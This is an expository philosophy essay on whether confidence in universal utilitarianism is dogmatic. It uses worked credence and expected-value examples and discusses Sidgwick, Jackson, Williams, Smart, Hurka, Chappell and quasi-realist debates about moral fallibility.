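# Is universal utilitarianism dogmatic? Confidence in one impartial moral principle when effects and morality are uncertain

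## What universal utilitarianism says and what one can be unsure of

Universal utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if it maximises total welfare, counting equally the welfare of every being that can fare well or badly. A being's welfare is how well its life goes for it. Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its classic form in 1789, John Stuart Mill defended it in 1861, and Henry Sidgwick worked it out at length in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907). Many critics object to its verdicts in particular cases, where it seems to permit terrible acts or demand too much. A separate complaint is that its supporters are too confident. People know so little about what their acts will cause, and disagree so much about morality, that it seems a careful person could not be sure of one rule that settles every choice anyone could face. Whether this complaint is fair depends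 on what exactly the theory claims and which kind of doubt bears on which claim.

### The parts of the principle

Sidgwick complained that people used the word "utilitarianism" for several unconnected theories. He reserved it for the theory that the objectively right conduct is whatever produces the most happiness on the whole, and suggested "Universalistic Hedonism" as a clearer though clumsy name. Hedonism here means that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. "Universalistic" distinguishes the theory from egoistic hedonism, which holds that each person ought to seek their own happiness.

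The word "universal" refers to whose happiness counts. Sidgwick included all sentient beings, animals as well as humans, because he thought it arbitrary to leave out any of their pleasures. He also included people not yet born, since when someone lives doesn't affect how much their happiness is worth. He did not think universal benevolence was the only proper motive, because by the utilitarian standard people should act from affection or habit if that brings about more happiness.

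Universal utilitarianism is made up of several claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates the classic version into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. Five of these claims matter most here.

One claim is that only consequences count. If Anna promised last week to help Ben, the promise bears on what she should do today only through its effects, such as Ben's disappointment. Another is that only welfare counts among the consequences, so beauty and knowledge matter only when they make someone's life go better. G. E. Moore, a critic of hedonism, rejected this restriction and put both on his list of goods. The claim leaves open what welfare consists in. Many readers conclude from Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would feed a person a lifetime of delightful illusions,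 that a good life takes more than pleasure. A utilitarian can agree and say that welfare lies in getting what one wants, including real friends and real achievements. Universal utilitarianism as defined above allows either view of welfare, so it is broader than Sidgwick's hedonism.

The principle also requires adding up everyone's welfare. The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is misleading because a large gain to one person can outweigh small gains to several. The principle ranks acts by total welfare, which can give a different ranking from average welfare when an act changes how many people there will be. Ten people with 9 units of welfare each have a total of 90, while twelve with 8 each have 96, so the principle ranks the larger, slightly less happy population as better. Sidgwick held that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average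 happiness is greatest.

Universal utilitarianism is also impartial, giving equal weight to the same amount of welfare, whoever has it. Finally, an act is right only if it produces the largest available sum of welfare, so an act that falls one unit short is wrong, however much good it does.

An invented case shows how much depends on single parts of the theory. Anna can keep some money or give it to her friend Ben or to one of two strangers, Carla and Dan. Without the money, Anna, Ben and Carla each have 16 units of welfare, and Dan, who is very badly off, has 1. The table gives everyone's welfare after each choice.

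| What Anna does | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | 25 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| Gives it to Ben | 16 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 63 |
| Gives it to Carla | 16 | 16 | 36 | 1 | 69 |
| Gives it to Dan | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

A universal utilitarian has to say that Anna should give the money to Carla, because 69 is the largest sum. An egoist looks only at Anna's column and tells her to keep the money. Someone who thinks friends should count double adds Ben's figure a second time, so giving to Ben scores 93 and giving to Carla scores 85. A prioritarian, who gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, might add up the square roots of the figures, so that helping Dan scores 16 and helping Carla scores 15.

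All these people agree that only consequences matter, that welfare is the only thing of value in them, and that Anna ought to do what is best. They disagree only about weights, yet they would send the money to four different places. The prioritarian's answer also depends on the choice of curve. With a gentler curve than the square root, Carla would get the money again. Utilitarians do not have to pick a curve, which is part of why their view is appealing and looks so exact. But when two acts produce the same sum of welfare and distribute it differently, both are right by the utilitarian formula alone, and Sidgwick had to add a preference for equal shares to break the tie.

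### Doubts about the facts and doubts about morality

A person may be unsure whether it is wrong to boil shrimps alive because she does not know whether they feel pain. This is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the facts, especially about what an act will cause. She may also be sure that shrimps feel pain but unsure whether their pain counts as much as an equal pain of hers. This is moral uncertainty, and discoveries about the nervous system of shrimps may not remove it. Uncertainty is moral if she could still have it when she knew every relevant fact.

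The same two doubts arise wherever the principle has large implications. A donor may be unsure whether a charity's money reaches the people it is for, and also whether she owes distant strangers as much as she owes her neighbours. Sidgwick separated the two doubts when he discussed future people. He wrote that the interests of posterity concern a utilitarian as much as those of the living, except to the extent that the effects on posterity are more uncertain. He therefore allowed a discount for uncertainty about the facts, but not for distance in time.

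A utilitarian has to handle the two doubts differently. Suppose her credence that shrimps feel pain is 0.3, where a credence is a degree of confidence from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). She can then give their possible pain three tenths of the weight she would give it if she were certain they felt it. She cannot do the same with her doubt about whether the pain counts equally, because her principle implies that it does. To give that doubt any weight, she has to consider how confident she is in the principle itself.

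Her confidence in universal utilitarianism also depends on her confidence in each of its five claims. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in each claim and thinks that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. Her credence in universal utilitarianism should then be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. Treating the claims as independent probably makes this figure too low, since someone who accepts that only welfare matters has some reason to think that everyone's welfare matters alike. Still, nobody can consistently be more confident in universal utilitarianism than in the claim they trust least.

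Some doubts are hard to classify, such as whether Jones's preference that a thing be done is stronger than Smith's preference that it be left undone. One can learn which of two things Jones prefers by asking what he would choose, but there is no single chooser to ask whose preference is stronger. If there is a fact about this that nobody can discover, the doubt is empirical. If there is no such fact, the sum that the principle requires does not exist in this case. Sidgwick openly assumed that every pleasure and pain has some quantity that one can weigh, at least roughly, against every other, since maximising a sum of things with no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity". He added that comparing human feelings with those of animals is especially obscure, though no more so for utilitarians than for anyone else who thinks animal pain matters at all.

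### Jackson's three drugs

Even someone with no moral doubts needs to know what to do when they don't know all the facts. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the classic illustration in 1991. A doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but bothersome skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way to find out which is which.

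Jackson's description contains no numbers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns values of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to John's death, and treats B and C as equally likely to be the cure. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. If drug A is certain to bring partial relief, its expected value is 90, so Jill should prescribe it.

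The numbers are arbitrary, but the verdict does not depend much on them. Fred Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, retells the story with a worse disease and a safe drug worth 75, and the safe drug is still the better choice. For B to have a higher expected utility than A, Jill's credence that B is the cure would have to exceed 0.95 on the Encyclopedia's values and 0.875 on Feldman's. Both sets of values also implausibly treat death as only as bad as a cure is good. If death is a hundred times as bad, the threshold on the Encyclopedia's figures rises above 0.999.

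Jill knows that drug A is not the best choice, because either B or C would do more for John. So in choosing A she cannot be following the advice to do whatever is most likely to be best, since B and C each have an even chance of being best and A has none. She has reason to avoid B because the result would be very bad if she guessed wrong.

Philosophers therefore distinguish senses of "ought". In the objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is in fact the cure, as a fully informed doctor would. In the subjective sense, she ought to do what is best given her own credences. Many writers add a third, "prospective" sense, which depends on what her evidence supports, whatever she believes. If she misread a journal and became convinced that B was the cure, she subjectively ought to prescribe B, but on her evidence she still ought to prescribe A. Some philosophers think only one of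 these is the real moral "ought"; others accept several. Jackson thought ethics must give a central place to a sense that an agent can act on. Sahar Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes his reason: nothing can guide a person's choice unless it is somehow "present to the agent's mind".

Utilitarians are divided in the same way. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. Utilitarians who judge acts by their actual results say that Alice acted wrongly but deserves no blame. Those who judge by expected results say that she acted rightly but was unlucky. Read strictly, the definition at the start of this section makes an act's rightness depend on its actual results. It leaves open what Jill and Alice ought to do given what they know, and the usual utilitarian answer is that they should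 maximise expected total welfare.

That answer relies on an assumption that is not part of the principle. Suppose one policy is sure to produce 100 units of welfare, while another has an even chance of producing 210 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 105 against 100, but a person can believe that more total welfare is always better and still refuse it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, requires a utilitarian only to give higher numbers to outcomes with more welfare. She need not give twice the number to an outcome with twice the welfare, so she can be cautious about risk. Someone could therefore be certain of utilitarianism as a ranking of outcomes and quite unsure whether to maximize expected welfare.

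### What makes an act right, and how to decide

None of this shows that Jill should calculate total welfare at the bedside. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who call the theory unworkable confuse an account of what makes acts right (now usually called a criterion of rightness) with a method for deciding what to do (a decision procedure). The laws of physics determine where a golf ball lands, but golfers do not solve equations before they swing. Similarly, total welfare could determine which acts are right even if people would do better to decide by another method, such as following ordinary moral rules. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgment, and Mill thought it a misunderstanding to suppose that people should have the whole world in mind when they act.

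Some critics reply that a principle defeats itself if people should mostly not think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of an investor who measures success by total return but may get the best return by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. The answer seems right as far as consistency goes. But the more a utilitarian relies on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a method for making decisions, the less her confidence in the criterion helps her decide what to do in a particular case.

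Expected value does not close that gap by itself. Some utilitarians recommend it as the practical method because we cannot know actual results, but Feldman thinks this makes matters worse. To compute an act's actual value, we need to know what it would cause and what that is worth. To compute its expected value, we need to know every outcome it might have, the value of each, and the probability of each on our evidence. A real doctor in Jill's position could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in any dose or combination, and thousands of possible histories of the world could follow each choice. Jackson's case is easy only because it limits the options to three and assumes that only John's health is at stake. Feldman's argument does not challenge the criterion itself, but it does challenge the idea that moving to expected value gives utilitarians a usable method.

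After working out a rule for the ideal size of a population, Sidgwick admitted that its "show of exactness" was grotesquely out of keeping with how rough such calculations must be in practice. He argued that rough reasoning goes better when we keep in view the exact calculation it approximates. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts the measurements, but it doesn't help someone who doubts whether total welfare, equally weighted, is the right thing to approximate. A person could know all the facts and still be unsure of any part of that standard. This raises the question of whether anyone can hold so exact a principle without claiming to know more than anyone does.

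## What it is to hold a moral principle dogmatically

People who call universal utilitarianism dogmatic may mean that the principle admits no exceptions, that its supporters are certain of it, that no evidence or argument would change their confidence, or that they refuse to examine objections. The first complaint is about the theory's content, while the other three are about the people who hold it, who can differ in how sure they are, how far an argument would move them, and whether they listen to objections.

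The complaint about exceptions applies to many more theories than utilitarianism. "Keep your promises" has exceptions, but if someone managed to write them all into the rule, the new rule would have none. Even a theory with several basic duties can settle every case. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that people have duties to keep promises, to help others and to avoid harming them, among others. Each binds only other things equal, so a weightier duty can override it. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, explains that Ross thought there is always a precise truth about which duty weighs more, though people often cannot detect it. Ross therefore called a right act a "fortunate act". Neither theory implies anything about how sure of it anyone should be, although the utilitarian looks more dogmatic because he can state in one sentence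 what makes an act right and Ross cannot.

Being immovable is also different from refusing to listen. One person may hear out every critic and never change his mind, while another avoids critics because he suspects they would change it. Some refusals can be defended, and Bernard Williams defended one in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), where he argued against utilitarianism and J. J. C. Smart argued for it. Williams described a man who thinks certain situations so monstrous that working out what he would do in them is "insane, if not merely frivolous". Utilitarians recognise no such limit and keep thinking about these cases. Williams complained that they would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Refusing a question, as Williams's man does, is different from refusing to hear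 an objection to his own principles, but when a critic's objection takes the form of a horrible case, refusing to consider the case is a way of avoiding the objection.

### Four believers

Three invented utilitarians hold the principle in different ways. Nora's credence in universal utilitarianism is 0.95. She reads the critics, and a good argument against any part of the principle would lower her credence. Felix's credence is only 0.6, but he settled on it as a student, no longer reads about ethics and changes the subject when a friend raises a difficulty. Irene is certain. She enjoys moral argument and will listen to anyone, but she assumes that each objection has an answer she has not found yet.

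Felix is the least confident of the three but does not seem the least dogmatic, so dogmatism is probably not just high confidence. Nora may well be overconfident. If she treats the five claims that make up the principle as independent, she needs a credence of about 0.99 in each to reach 0.95 overall, and few people have arguments that good. But overconfidence is having more confidence than one's reasons support, and an overconfident person can still respond to new reasons. Felix's 0.6 may be closer to what the arguments support, but only by luck, since he would have kept the same figure if the arguments had gone the other way.

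It can be hard to tell whether a real utilitarian is dogmatic. In *Why Are There So Few Utilitarians*, a blogger reports very high confidence in utilitarianism, admits that most philosophers disagree, and tries to explain why they do. The blogger also admits to being unable to make sense of some other disputes, such as when parts make up a whole. This suggests that the blogger's confidence varies with the subject, and giving reasons invites criticism. But neither shows whether a good objection would lower the blogger's confidence in utilitarianism.

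Helen rejects utilitarianism. Like Ross, she thinks there are several basic duties, which people have to weigh case by case. Her theory has no formula for weighing them, and she often doesn't know which duty should prevail. But she is certain that no single principle underlies these duties, and she won't discuss whether promise-keeping and gratitude might matter only because they make lives go better. She is therefore dogmatic about her theory, though tentative about particular acts. Nora, by contrast, can say exactly what her principle implies once she knows the facts of a case, but she still doubts the principle.

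### Sidgwick's use of the word

Sidgwick used "dogmatic" for a rival of utilitarianism, one of three forms of intuitionism he distinguished. By intuitionism he meant the view that people can know some kinds of act to be right without considering their further consequences. According to the Perceptional form, people see directly that a particular act is right. Dogmatic intuitionists accept the general rules of common-sense morality, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, as axioms. They think that ordinary people already grasp these rules with what Sidgwick called "really clear and finally valid intuition", and that the moralist only has to define them precisely and remove conflicts between them. Philosophical intuitionists look for one or more deeper principles from which those rules follow and which explain why they hold.

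Sidgwick objected that even a tidy and consistent code of common-sense rules would look like an accidental collection. A person could agree with every rule in it and still want to know why those rules are the right ones. The objection drew on his own experience. In notes published after his death, he recalled that the rules of his upbringing had sometimes struck him as "merely dogmatic, unreasoned, incoherent", and that Mill's utilitarianism came as a relief. As an undergraduate he had to read William Whewell's *Elements of Morality*, which gave him the impression that intuitionists were hopelessly loose in their definitions compared with mathematicians.

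Sidgwick later realised that his own position also rested on an axiom he had not derived from anything further. Mill had not given him a reason to sacrifice his own happiness for the general happiness, and he concluded that he could recognise such a duty only through a basic intuition that a rational person ought to aim at universal happiness. He became, in his words, "a Utilitarian again, but on an Intuitional basis". He claimed that his axiom met the four conditions he set for the highest certainty, and that the common-sense rules did not. A critic can therefore call Sidgwick's utilitarianism dogmatic in his own sense only by showing that his examination was lax.

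Hurka thinks Sidgwick's case against his pluralist opponents was unfair. Sidgwick's examples of their principles were absolute ones, such as speaking the truth without regard to consequences, and he treated a clash between two duties as a contradiction that proved one of them mistaken. Ross's duties do not contradict each other, because each holds only other things equal. A man who has promised to meet a friend and comes upon injured people on the way has one such duty to keep the promise and another to help. Sidgwick also strongly criticized pluralists for being unable to weigh duties precisely, but treated his own difficulty in comparing pleasures as a practical inconvenience. If Hurka is right, this is a kind of dogmatism that a person's credence in a theory does not reveal, since someone can be open to every objection and still hold rival theories to a higher standard than his own.

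Hurka thinks some commentators exaggerate when they contrast a cautious Sidgwick with dogmatic successors such as Moore and Ross, because many of those successors also insisted that moral intuition can be mistaken. Helen's attitude is therefore no more part of Ross's theory than Irene's is part of utilitarianism.

### How far an objection should move a credence

We can state the difference between high confidence and certainty exactly with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, and a credence of 0.9 that the principle is true means odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Suppose an objection is four times as likely to arise if the principle is false as if it is true. For example, the principle might conflict with a moral conviction that survives careful reflection. We would expect such a conflict if the principle were false,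 but an error in the conviction could also produce one if the principle were true. We then divide the odds by four, which gives 2.25 to 1, or a credence of 2.25/3.25, about 0.69.

A credence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The same objection reduces those odds to 24.75 to 1, a credence of about 0.96. The table shows the results for several starting credences after one, two or four independent objections of this strength.

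| Credence at the start | After one objection | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the bottom row never changes. Someone who is certain gives zero probability to the principle being false, and zero multiplied by four is zero. If she allowed even a one-in-a-million chance that she was wrong, her confidence would fall to just below one half after ten such objections. Irene could apply the rule correctly all her life and never become less confident, so her mistake, if she makes one, is in her starting probability. Ten objections lower confidence this much only if they are independent. Ten stories in which a utilitarian has to kill one person to save several count for little more than one objection, because anyone who has heard the first should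 expect the others whether or not the principle is true.

Felix doesn't follow the rule. An objection this strong should lower his confidence in the principle from 0.6 to 0.27, so he should come to think it is probably false, but he never hears the objection.

People can also be immovable without being certain, if they think every objection is equally likely whether the principle is true or false. Suppose Felix starts listening to objections but decides that all anti-utilitarian feelings are left over from childhood training, which he would have had whether or not the principle was true. Such a feeling then gives him no evidence either way, and his confidence stays at 0.6. Smart once leaned towards this view of such feelings, but he saw that approval of the utilitarian principle might come from moral training as well. Anyone who discounts anti-utilitarian feelings for that reason needs to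 explain why they don't also discount approval of the principle.

Some philosophers doubt that a moral principle can have a probability between 0 and 1, because a basic moral principle, if true, could not have been false, whereas a coin could land either way. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that people do have intermediate confidence in moral claims. He doesn't think this is enough, since confidence may have no good grounds, and it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very sure of his moral views. Sepielli therefore uses epistemic probabilities. Saying that utilitarianism has an epistemic probability of 0.35 expresses partial confidence in it, much as saying "it will rain" expresses a belief about the weather, and the statement can be mistaken whatever the speaker feels. Moral arguments can raise such a probability without raising it to 1. For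 example, if simpler theories are more plausible, other things equal, and welfare is at least one of the things that matter, then utilitarianism becomes more likely.

He does not settle what determines the exact numbers. Evidence about a coin is easier to get than the result of its next toss, but all basic moral truths seem equally open to reflection, so it is unclear which should count as evidence for the others. The figures in the table are therefore best read as showing how confidence ought to respond to an objection of a given strength, not as measuring any real objection.

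The table also leaves out resilience, which is how little a credence would change if new evidence or arguments came in. Two people with the same credence can have reason to change it by different amounts because one credence is more resilient than the other. Suppose somebody has tossed one coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin. A person who knows this, and who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, has a credence of one half, for each coin, that it will land heads next time. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the person's credence in heads on the next toss rises to about 0.5005 for the first coin and about 0.92 for the second.

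A scholar who has spent thirty years on the objections to utilitarianism and has a confidence of 0.6 in it is like someone with the well-tested coin. She has already counted most of the objections she meets, and it would be a mistake to count them again. A student who has read one chapter and has the same confidence should expect it to change a great deal. Neither the scholar nor Felix changes much in conversation, but she is steady because she has examined the objections, while he is steady because he has avoided them. To find out whether a steady believer is dogmatic, we therefore have to ask how they became steady.

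Sidgwick expected his confidence in a claim to change when someone else denied it and he had no more reason to suspect a mistake in the other mind than in his own. Comparing the two judgments, he wrote, "reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality". He described the result as an alternation between affirming the claim and being neutral about it, which he thought very different from scientific certainty. This state is awkward to represent with a single number, and it differs from both Irene's and Felix's.

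### Theories and the people who hold them

Williams made the charge against the theory itself. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it more eagerly. In a second case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. According to Williams, utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and "regards" these as "obviously the right answers". He added that many people would wonder whether the answer about George could be right at all, and that even someone who came to accept the answer about Jim might not find it obvious.

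The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends utilitarianism, replies that only people can regard things as obvious, because theories have no beliefs. He thinks his objection holds even if we stop speaking of theories as if they had minds. A theory can imply what Jim should do, but it can't determine how confident anyone should be in the theory itself. Even if utilitarianism obviously implies that Jim should shoot, we can conclude that he obviously should only if utilitarianism is also obviously true. Likewise, a detective's theory that the butler committed the murder may obviously imply that the butler wasn't in London that night, even though it is far from obvious that he wasn't.

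Someone who accepts utilitarianism can be more confident in some of its verdicts than in others. Suppose a woman's credence in utilitarianism is 0.6 and she is sure what it implies in Williams's cases of Jim and George. Her credence that Jim should shoot must then be at least 0.6. If half of the remaining 0.4 is in theories on which he should also shoot, because saving nineteen lives outweighs the wrong of killing one person who would die anyway, it is 0.8. If George should refuse the job on all her other theories, her credence that he should take it stays at 0.6. She should therefore be surer about Jim than about George, even though utilitarianism is equally clear about both cases, and this fits the difference Williams noticed.

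A critic might say that the complaint was always about utilitarians, who find these answers obvious. Chappell answers that this assumes they are fully confident in their theory, and he thinks nobody should be fully confident in any moral theory. He gives a good deal of weight to views close to utilitarianism, such as those that allow some partiality towards friends and family or take account of what people deserve, but almost none to theories based on strict duties. He adds that people are often too sure about how unsure others should be, since that depends on how good the arguments are.

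Williams can also be read less literally. His deeper worry was about which considerations go into finding the answer. He thought that each person has a special responsibility for what he himself does, and that utilitarians leave this out. On their view, once Jim knows the facts, the only things that count against killing the one person are that person's death and Jim's own distress, so someone who fully accepted the theory would have little to hesitate over. This is a serious objection, but it concerns the content of the principle. It is a reason to be less confident in utilitarianism, and a utilitarian who lowered her credence in response would be answering the charge of dogmatism.

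Critics can still say that a theory which settles every case encourages people to commit to it wholly. Students learn that a utilitarian must accept this or that shocking verdict, and they come to think that intellectual honesty demands accepting it. A vaguer theory leaves them uncertain, as they ought to be. Chappell grants part of this. He thinks people should look for a theory that answers every moral question but never commit themselves wholly to any one theory. But someone who can't help committing himself wholly to whatever he believes may do better with an incomplete theory, because its gaps make up for his overcommitment.

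That concession matters little to utilitarianism in theory but may matter more in practice. How people behave after learning a principle is an empirical question, and neither Chappell nor his critics offer measurements. If the principle makes people closed-minded, that is no evidence that it is false. But closed-mindedness has bad effects, so utilitarians have a utilitarian reason to care about how they teach the principle, and perhaps about whether they teach it.

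### If morality is not a matter of fact

Credences in a principle make sense if there is something to be right or wrong about. Smart did not think there was, at least in Sidgwick's sense. He accepted non-cognitivism, the view that basic moral judgments express attitudes or feelings rather than state facts, so he gave up trying to prove utilitarianism. Instead he appealed to "generalized benevolence", the disposition to seek happiness, or good consequences of some kind, for all mankind or perhaps all sentient beings. He thought anybody worth discussing ethics with has this feeling to some degree. He hoped to persuade such people by clearing away confusions, and he did not think it an objection that some clear-headed people would remain unpersuaded.

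One answer is that nobody can be dogmatic about an attitude of this kind. A person who loves music doesn't claim to know anything that other people miss, so it makes no sense to tell her that she should be only 60% sure. *Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty*, a short online essay by a subjectivist, draws this conclusion. It argues that if one person thinks bribery wrong and another thinks it acceptable, neither is mistaken, just as neither would be if they disagreed about the taste of apples, so there is no correct morality to be uncertain about. The essay allows that people may be unsure what they will value later, but its writer chooses to give those future values no weight. A reader replied that one could be wrong about subjectivism. This reply has some force, because somebody whose credence is 0.8 that there are no moral facts still has a credence of 0.2 that there are some, and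 she needs a view about what they might be if they exist.

The other answer is that attitudes can be closed to reasons too, as Smart's own development suggests. When he wrote the first version of his essay, published in 1961, he thought that anyone who rejected utilitarianism had to be hard-hearted, confused, an unthinking follower of tradition or under the influence of a religious system that philosophy could undermine. He could use this list to explain away every opponent before hearing the argument, even though he took the disagreement to be one of feeling.

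By 1973 Smart had become less sure. He discussed a sheriff who can prevent a riot that will kill hundreds only by framing and executing an innocent man, and who knows that nobody will find out. Smart admitted that a consistent utilitarian must tell the sheriff to do it, and that he was unhappy with this conclusion even in his most utilitarian moods. He was also unhappy with the opposite conclusion, because it lets hundreds die painfully. He was somewhat drawn both to testing particular feelings by the general principle and to testing the principle by particular feelings, and he thought it possible that no ethical system would satisfy even one person at all times. He had these doubts even though he did not suppose that there was a moral fact to discover.

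Quasi-realists start from the view that moral judgments express attitudes, and they try to justify ordinary talk of moral truth and error on that basis. One of them, Simon Blackburn, takes "I might be wrong" to mean roughly that my attitude might not survive if I became better informed, more sensitive or more coherent. Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, objects that this works only up to a point. Suppose Nora's benevolence would survive every change that she would count as an improvement. Then she can make no sense of the thought that it is mistaken, although she can still say that someone else's equally stable attitude is mistaken. She is therefore safe from a kind of error to which she thinks other people are open, which looks like the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid.

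Blackburn answered that Egan had confused an attitude that no improvement would undermine with one that nothing Nora would recognise as an improvement would undermine. These differ because Nora may be a poor judge of improvements. Ridge (2015), in *I Might be Fundamentally Mistaken*, argues that quasi-realists still need a general account of what it is to judge oneself fallible, even about a belief one takes to be stable. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* concludes instead that if moral judgments only express attitudes, nobody can coherently believe that they might be fundamentally mistaken. Perhaps, then, a utilitarian like Smart cannot doubt his deepest attitude in the way that Nora, who believes in moral facts, can doubt her principle.

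Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, thinks the charge of smugness still has a use in conversations where people who disagree try to work out how to live together. He treats "dogmatic smugness" as a vice whose opposite is a craven lack of confidence, and admits to being pretty smug himself about the wrongness of torture. In his view, people should not demand that others be more open to influence than they are themselves, and anyone who keeps to this reciprocity is not smug, whatever the status of moral facts.

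That rule is incomplete, because two fanatics who expect no openness from each other would both satisfy it. Lenman also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a person whom nobody could ever persuade, such as a fanatic, would gain little from moral discussion and would risk being shut out of cooperative life, while a pushover would be easy to manipulate. The useful disposition combines some firmness with some tendency to move towards what others think. A utilitarian who regards her principle as an attitude may or may not meet that standard, and Smart came closer to meeting it in 1973 than in 1961.

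## How much confidence the arguments for the principle give

Smart stopped trying to prove utilitarianism because he thought there was no moral fact to prove. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact needs arguments, and her confidence should depend on how good they are. The two best-known arguments come from Sidgwick, who appealed to principles he thought people could see to be true on reflection, and the economist John Harsanyi, who used assumptions about risk to derive the conclusion that people's welfare should be added up.

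### Sidgwick's axioms

For Sidgwick, a proposition is self-evident if someone who understands it properly can see that it is true without inferring it from anything else. He thought three axioms met this standard.

According to the axiom of justice, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, the mere fact that they are different people cannot make it right for A to treat B that way. Some difference in their natures or circumstances has to justify it. Sidgwick preferred this to the Golden Rule, which he found imprecise because a person might want help in doing wrong and be willing to return it. The axiom settles few cases by itself and only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats others in a way he would complain of if they did the same to him.

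According to the axiom of prudence, a person has no reason to care more about one moment of their life than another just because it comes earlier. They may still prefer a small good today to a greater one next year if the later good is uncertain.

Sidgwick reached the axiom of benevolence by analogy. Universal good is made up of the goods of different individuals, just as one person's good on the whole is made up of the goods of different moments. He found it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He also found it evident that a rational being must aim at good generally, not just at one part of it. He concluded that each person is morally bound to care about anyone else's good as much as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

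These axioms seemed as evident to him as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. "I ought to keep my promises" seemed less evident, and he thought it needed a reason even if it was true.

The axioms do not amount to utilitarianism because they leave open what is good, so Sidgwick also had to argue that happiness is the only ultimate good. Skelton (2008), in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, counts six basic intuitions in Sidgwick's whole case for utilitarianism, including that a greater quantity of pleasure is always preferable to a smaller one. Sidgwick still thought he had improved on Mill, who reasoned that since each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all of them taken together. Sidgwick replied that if each person desires only their own happiness, nobody desires the general happiness, and that only something like the axiom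 of benevolence can fill the gap in Mill's argument.

### The axioms under Sidgwick's own tests

Sidgwick set four conditions for a proposition to have the highest certainty. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, because people easily mistake strong feelings and familiar opinions for insight. For example, people who know their society's etiquette seem to see at a glance what is polite, though custom alone decides it. The proposition must also be consistent with whatever else one accepts as self-evident. Finally, it must not be denied by people whose judgment one has no more reason to distrust than one's own. Sidgwick used these conditions against the rules of common-sense morality, which win general agreement only as long as they stay vague.

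Hurka and Skelton both think Sidgwick was much less strict with his own axioms than with the rules of common-sense morality. As Skelton points out, the axiom of justice doesn't specify which differences between people are reasonable grounds for treating them differently. "Aim at good generally" leaves open whether people should aim at it directly or by following rules that tend to promote it. Hurka adds that it is unclear whether to maximise the total good or the average. Sidgwick admitted that his axioms were too abstract to settle particular cases, though he had counted such vagueness against the common-sense rules.

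Careful reflection also turns up counterexamples. Hurka cites Derek Parfit's counterexample to the axiom of prudence, in which a patient with temporary amnesia doesn't know whether his operation is over. If it took place yesterday, it was long and agonising, but if it is still to come, it will be brief and hurt less. He will hope that it is over, which does not seem unreasonable, although it means hoping for more pain in his life as a whole.

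The axiom of benevolence looks even less secure. Sidgwick claimed that a "plain man", asked whether he might pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, would answer no without hesitation. Hurka replies that Sidgwick had done no survey and that many people would find the axiom too strict. Fewer still would agree that one may kill an innocent person whenever this brings slightly greater benefits to others. Sidgwick could explain part of this disagreement, since he thought that people do the most good by mainly looking after those close to them, so a utilitarian would recommend much of ordinary partiality. But this doesn't explain why most people think they may favour their friends even when doing so doesn't have good results.

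The analogy between moments and people gives little extra support. Hurka imagines someone who argues that because the pleasures in a life are only part of a larger whole that includes the pains, it is irrational to promote the pleasures alone. Nobody accepts this, because we have already decided that a whole made up of pleasures and pains isn't the one to promote. An egoist can say the same about the whole made up of everyone's happiness.

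Sidgwick cited Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant as evidence of consensus. But Kant accepted a duty of benevolence that other duties limit, and he did not think it permitted lying or killing. Hurka concludes that Sidgwick moved between two versions of his axiom. The first is a duty that holds other things equal. It is widely accepted, but it does not establish utilitarianism, since Ross, who was not a utilitarian, could accept it too. The second requires people always to bring about the most good, which does lead to utilitarianism, but a great many people reject it. Sidgwick had made a similar criticism of the defenders of promise-keeping, accusing them of having one version that people accept and another that is precise.

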